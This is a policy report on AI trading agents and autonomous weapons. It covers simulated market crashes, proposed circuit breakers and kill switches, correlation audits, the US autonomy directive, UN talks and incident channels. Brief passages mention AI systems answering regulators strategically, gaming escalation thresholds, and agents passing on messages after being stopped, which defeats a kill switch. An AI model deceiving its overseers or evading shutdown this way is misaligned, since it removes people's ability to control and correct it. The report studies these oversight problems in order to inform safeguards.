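Varying the agents' timing was more useful. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, the share of 400-agent runs that crashed after the fake report fell from 100 to 13 per cent. With 600 agents, 97 per cent of runs still crashed. Varied timing raises the number of agents needed for a crash, but enough of them can still overwhelm the buyers.

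### What authorities propose

In the June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden posed this as a research question and did not suggest what should trigger the guardrails. A guardrail aimed only at faulty models would have to identify their orders; otherwise, it would have to stop everyone from trading.

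Requiring human approval might not prevent a collective shift. If 400 customers have read the same false report and each receives a request to sell, most may approve the sale. Approval might still help because people answer at different times. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, irregular timing alone prevented most crashes with 400 agents, but nobody has tested whether human delays would have the same effect.

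Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks to commit in advance to support that starts automatically when prices fall by a stated amount. Suppose selling a share and buying it back later costs an agent 6 per cent of the share's value. The agent gains if others drive the price down 15 per cent, but loses money if a central bank stops the fall at 5 per cent. If it knows the bank will do that, it has no reason to sell. In their model, such a promise can rule out a run in which every agent sells because it expects the others to.

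That promise would give investors reason to take more risk, because they would know that the central bank will limit their losses. And when prices fall because of real bad news, the central bank would spend public money to hold them too high, with no person checking first. For such reasons, central banks usually prefer to decide case by case, but a committee cannot meet in time to respond to a crash that lasts four minutes.

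Danielsson and Uthemann also propose direct links between the authorities' AI systems and those of financial firms. A regulator's system would query each firm's system about how it would respond to a planned measure, add up the answers, send the result back and repeat the process. This could reveal, for example, that twenty firms all plan to sell to the same buyers. But a firm's system might answer strategically. The combined result would also give every firm the same information, and in Danielsson and Uthemann's own model, a precise public signal can help investors coordinate on a run. They also suggest an official register where firms would list the AI systems they use for critical functions.

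International guidance is more modest. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its decisions do not bind them. In June 2026 it published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (FSB, 2026). The final version followed in October with 12 practices, according to *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026). The law firm Orrick (2026) says the FSB did not intend the draft as an international standard or design it for the risks of the most advanced models. The draft was addressed to boards and senior managers, but it also encouraged firms and supervisors to share information.

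The trade association GFMA (2026) asked for the guidance to stay at the level of general principles that do not depend on particular technologies, and did not want examples of good practice to become detailed rules. This approach is reasonable for a bank's internal use of AI, where firms differ widely, but it does not suit a problem that arises from many firms' combined actions. Each firm can follow sensible principles and still choose the same trigger as its competitors.

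The FSB chair's warning has been more urgent than the FSB's guidance. In August, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) warned that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly fall and that frontier AI brought further risks.

### The case against more brakes

Trading halts help investors who can wait but harm those who need to sell immediately. An investor who must repay a lender by the afternoon cannot wait for a share to reopen, so they sell something else, which spreads the fall to another market. The investors in Wang and Saxena's study did not need cash. When the share's true value dropped 8 per cent, 400 agents without controls pushed the price about 10 per cent below the new value, and their investors ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended very close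 to the new value.

Shared safeguards can also create the correlation they are meant to control. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the freeze stopped only the agents, while the traders who bought at low prices kept trading. If agents did most of the buying in a real market, an identical freeze at every broker would remove the buyers too, much as firms' own safety pauses did in 2010. Kohli's results suggest varying the settings from firm to firm. Regulators would then have to accept that some firms stop later than others, which is hard to defend after a loss.

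Supervisors also have trouble seeing a collective shift building across firms. In Kohli's simulation, yearly volatility was 19.5 per cent without agents and 19.7 per cent when they managed 15 per cent of the market, so supervisors would have had almost no warning from this usual measure. The number of clients using each model did not predict the worst falls either. An index based on the agents' combined trades, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56 per cent of the variation between simulated markets.

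No single firm has the data for such an index, and client trades are confidential. Kohli's solution needs only totals. Suppose each of N clients' trades is put on a scale where its variance is 1. The variance of the total is N if the trades are independent and N² if they are identical, so:

effective number of independent clients = N² / variance of the total

For 1,000 clients, a variance of 1,000 in their total trades means that they act independently, and a variance of 400,000 means that they act like 2.5 independent clients. Each platform could add up its clients' trades, and the platforms could use encryption to combine their totals without revealing any of them. Adding a little random noise would protect individual clients. With 100,000 clients, even enough noise for strong protection changed the estimate by only about 0.2 per cent.

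This would be a practical version of the correlation audits that *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* recommends. It would need a law or agreement requiring platforms to take part. It would show that agents traded together, but not whether they shared a supplier, reacted to the same price or were colluding.

### Agents outside finance

Hard limits enforced by something other than the model are the easiest control to use outside markets, because one organisation can impose them without anyone else's agreement. A company can cap what a purchasing agent spends in a day, and a hospital can stop an agent from changing more than a few prescriptions without approval. Checking reports against a second source also works for any agent that acts on outside information, provided that the second source is independent.

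A market freeze works in other systems only if doing nothing is safe there. A trading agent can usually stop for ten minutes without harm. For the Virginia data centres in July 2026, however, the safe response was itself the collective shift, so staggered settings suit them better. Stopping agents may also not end their effects. OpenAI found that later agents used messages that stopped agents had left behind, so a kill switch for agents that share files has to deal with the files too.

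Market-wide halts are the hardest to copy, since they depend on exchanges that all trades pass through and a regulator that can set rules for those exchanges. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common governance the agents have. One organisation can stop all of its own agents. When several organisations share a marketplace, its operator could impose a pause, for example if thousands of shopping agents all switched to one energy supplier. On the open internet, no central authority governs all the agents, so many organisations would have to act separately at the same time to create a pause.

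## What restraints are possible between rival armed forces?

No authority can halt both sides of a conflict the way an exchange can halt trading, and a state that pauses while its rival keeps fighting may lose its forces. A restraint on automated forces therefore has to suit both sides, or be worth adopting whatever the rival does.

### A circuit breaker for the battlefield

In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, US Army officer Kyle Brown and academics Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton suggest adapting market circuit breakers to war. Governments would agree on an escalation metric, which might combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require all military AI systems to include a breaker that trips when the metric rises too fast. The breaker would pause or scale back offensive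 action by autonomous weapons and by software that advises commanders. Surveillance would continue, so commanders could still see what the other side was doing.

The suggested measures would probably miss the fastest fighting. In the hypothetical strait encounter described earlier, two drone swarms reacted to a false alarm and launched 120 missiles in two seconds, but the number of swarms, fronts and weapon types stayed the same. The metric would have to count launches to detect such an exchange.

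Suppose the breaker trips once the swarms have launched 30 missiles between them. Blue's second volley passes that number after 1.2 seconds.

| Who obeys the breaker | Missiles Blue launches | Missiles Red launches |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 60 | 60 |
| Both sides | 30 | 9 |
| Only Red | 30 | 9 |
| Only Blue | 30 | 60 |

The breaker prevents most of the launches if Red obeys, but Red then has 30 missiles flying towards it and has fired only nine. Red therefore has a strong reason to cheat, and Blue is worse off if it obeys while Red cheats. An attacker could also exploit the threshold by firing 30 missiles at once, tripping the breaker before the defender had fired.

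A more patient attacker could stay below the threshold and seize territory in small steps. Brown, Gould and Hamilton anticipate this and reply that the metric should capture subtler aggression and that the rules could let defenders respond in proportion. They also accept that a defender may lose a skirmish, because the pause would keep it from becoming a larger war.

That last argument is convincing when the fighting began by accident, but a state that expects a deliberate land grab is unlikely to sign a treaty that freezes its defences. The exception for defenders is also hard to program. Over the strait, each swarm's software classified its own side as the defender. If both swarms answered missile for missile, the exchange would stop growing but would not end.

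Verification is harder still. The proposal cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent for international cooperation. That organisation's inspectors check factories and stockpiles, which a state cannot replace overnight. A breaker is software, so a state could show inspectors one version and load another the next day. A thorough inspection would also reveal how the weapons recognise targets, and a rival could use that knowledge to deceive the weapons. Even two honest states would count launches with their own sensors and might disagree about whether the count had passed the threshold.

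Testing could start without a treaty. Brown, Gould and Hamilton want the Pentagon's AI office to simulate escalation and test circuit breakers. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has published a call for neutral test environments in which agents from different developers can interact. Rival armed forces are unlikely to submit their weapons software, but such tests could cover commercial models that several governments use.

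### What the US directive requires

Most existing rules concern human control within one country's forces. The best-known is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and it explains how officials may approve one. Kahn (2023) points out in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that it bans no type of weapon. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive an operator has always been in the loop. But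 the phrase "human in the loop", which normally means that a person must approve an action before a machine takes it, appears nowhere in the directive.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive leaves unclear what an appropriate level of judgement is and who decides. Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship under missile attack cannot follow the same procedure as an aircraft on a planned raid. But a rival cannot tell from the directive's wording when a US weapon will fire.

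Other provisions are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get an operator's input. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions off. Testers must use adversaries that adapt and look for unexpected emergent behaviour. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this in an urgent case.

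The directive exempts some defensive weapons from that senior review if an operator supervises them and they target equipment. One exemption covers weapons that protect bases and crewed vehicles by intercepting sudden or massed attacks. Another covers the defence of drones already on operations. Its wording is not limited to interception, so it might also cover firing at whatever launched the attack. The weapons most likely to meet a rival's automated forces at machine speed may therefore be exempt from the senior review, though they still need testing.

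The directive does not cover cyber weapons. SIPRI's essay describes how one state's attacking agent and another's defending agent might each learn that aggression works best and keep escalating in response to each other, with real-world consequences.

These provisions date from January 2023 and may have changed since. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the Pentagon that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to provoke incidents. A Senate bill would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch and would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks. NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't specify what that judgement would involve.

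### Approval, veto or limits

A person can control a weapon by approving each action, by supervising it with the power to veto its actions, or by setting limits before it starts.

Human approval of an attack works when the person approving it has enough time and some independent information. NOTUS cites reports that the language model Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran, or one every 86 seconds. If ten officers had shared the work equally, each would have had about 14 minutes per attack, with no breaks. Early in the war, US forces mistakenly hit a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military site. An officer who sees only the faulty data is unlikely to catch such a mistake. At a hearing in Washington, critics warned that targeting could outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military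 targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Requiring approval would have prevented the accidental exchange over the strait, because an officer would have had time to question the flash of sunlight. In a real attack, Blue might have lost its drones during the same wait. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress set a legal minimum decision time before an autonomous lethal attack. Such a law would weaken a country's defences less if it exempted the interception of missiles already in flight, where seconds matter most and the risk of escalation is low.

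A veto is much weaker at machine speed. In the strait encounter, all 120 missiles had launched before an alert reached either headquarters. Under the directive, a weapon is operator-supervised only if its design lets operators stop an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". A swarm that fires all its missiles in two seconds would probably fail that test unless the missiles could be recalled. A veto is still useful over weapons that fire slowly, circle before they strike or wait for further orders.

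Limits set beforehand work at any speed. Suppose Blue's swarm may launch only ten missiles before an officer has to release more. After the false alarm, Blue launches 3, Red 9, Blue 7 and Red 21, and the exchange ends with 40 missiles launched instead of 120. Red's software also responds only to launches, so Blue's cap reduces the number of missiles Red fires at Blue from 60 to 30, even though Red accepted no limit.

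But in a deliberate attack, the same cap would leave 50 of Blue's missiles waiting for an officer while the enemy shot down the drones carrying them. Whether a state adopts such a cap will depend on whether it fears an accident more than a surprise attack.

Limits also reflect only what the people who set them foresaw. A cap chosen for an empty strait may be far too high when fishing boats are nearby. It is probably best to combine the methods, with strict limits on what weapons may do in the first seconds and human approval before a larger or longer-range force joins in.

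### The talks in Geneva

Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian opposition had put the outcome in doubt on 4 September 2026, the last day of three years of expert talks. The chair of the expert group later told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus that day.

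The UN agreement on lethal autonomous weapons is not a treaty. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced it, and that campaigners accused leading countries of stalling. A United Nations transcript of the closing session records Turkey's view that the wording on human control created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control.

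States use similar words for different obligations. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO. Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. According to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, one delegation at consultations on a draft in January 2026 wanted to ban systems that did not allow such control, as well as unpredictable systems.

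Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* reported that by November 2025, 46 countries considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiating a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaigners, wanted the treaty's review conference on 16 to 20 November 2026 (Reaching Critical Will, *Seventh CCW Review Conference*) to authorise those negotiations, and pointed to a procedural alternative if consensus failed.

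Even a binding treaty might do little to prevent a flash war, because its main purpose is to limit suffering, especially among civilians. Two swarms that destroy only each other over open water might injure nobody and still start a war.

### Restraints that need less trust

Rival states can agree to keep their weapons a minimum distance apart, because each can often see where the other's weapons are even though it cannot see their software. If two swarms carry missiles with a range of 30 kilometres and stay 50 kilometres apart, neither can hit the other, whatever their software does. Each side can check the distance by radar. The rule will fail if both states claim the same waters and refuse to leave, and it does little against long-range missiles.

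Time limits are harder for a rival to check, but a state can benefit from them even if its rival does not adopt them. If a drone's permission to fire expires after two hours unless a commander renews it, a drone that loses contact will not still have permission the next day, when the political situation may have changed.

States can also delay retaliation. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone. Trump approved strikes in response, then called them off shortly before they were due. He said the strikes could have killed about 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. An automated response would have left no chance to reconsider. Waiting is much easier after the loss of a single drone than when missiles are heading for a state's command centres.

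Hotlines are too slow for use during a rapid exchange between automated forces, but they can affect what happens next. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty* by mistake, President Johnson used the line to tell Soviet leaders that the US aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet leaders might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the Arab–Israeli war.

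A hotline is useful only if the other side answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. An incident channel between lower-ranking officers may be easier to keep open, because answering it is routine and carries less political meaning. After a clash between automated systems, each side could use the channel to say that it had not ordered an attack and was holding its other forces back. The rival might not believe the message, but could compare it with what those forces were doing.

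Rules of conduct can prevent some clashes. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 after years of dangerous manoeuvres between their ships. It banned each navy from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at the other's ships, and officers met every year to discuss violations. The agreement needed no inspectors, because each crew could see how the other ship behaved, and both navies wanted to avoid collisions.

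Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. It might set minimum distances, prohibit drones from aiming targeting radar at each other and establish who answers when a crew radios an uncrewed vessel. Drones have already been involved in incidents between rival forces. In 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized a US underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. In 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of a US drone over the Black Sea, and US operators brought the drone down in the water.

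Programmers could write many of these rules into a drone's software, and the drone would follow them more consistently than a reckless pilot would. But a rival that knew a drone always turned away at 500 metres could use that rule to push it out of disputed waters. States would therefore need to agree that both sides keep their distance.

### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could serve the purpose described above if it reaches military officers and both governments treat a clash between drones as an AI incident.

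Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

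Without a text, "involved" could describe an officer who approves every shot or one who set a swarm's limits a week earlier. A narrower written precedent is the White House's account of a November 2024 meeting between Xi and President Biden, which records that both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is easier to interpret because it concerns one rare decision, for which there is usually at least some time to think.

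On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, from the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out Britain's plan to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 is a useful forum because it includes the United States, China and Russia. But these aims apply to AI generally, and armed forces are likely to resist disclosure and outside checks more than companies do.

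Meanwhile, the United States is reorganising its forces around uncrewed weapons. A Pentagon memo of the same date sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability, Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to name its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The other milestones Vincent describes concern robotics careers, guidance to the armed forces and legal powers to buy equipment, not how the new forces should behave when they meet a rival's.
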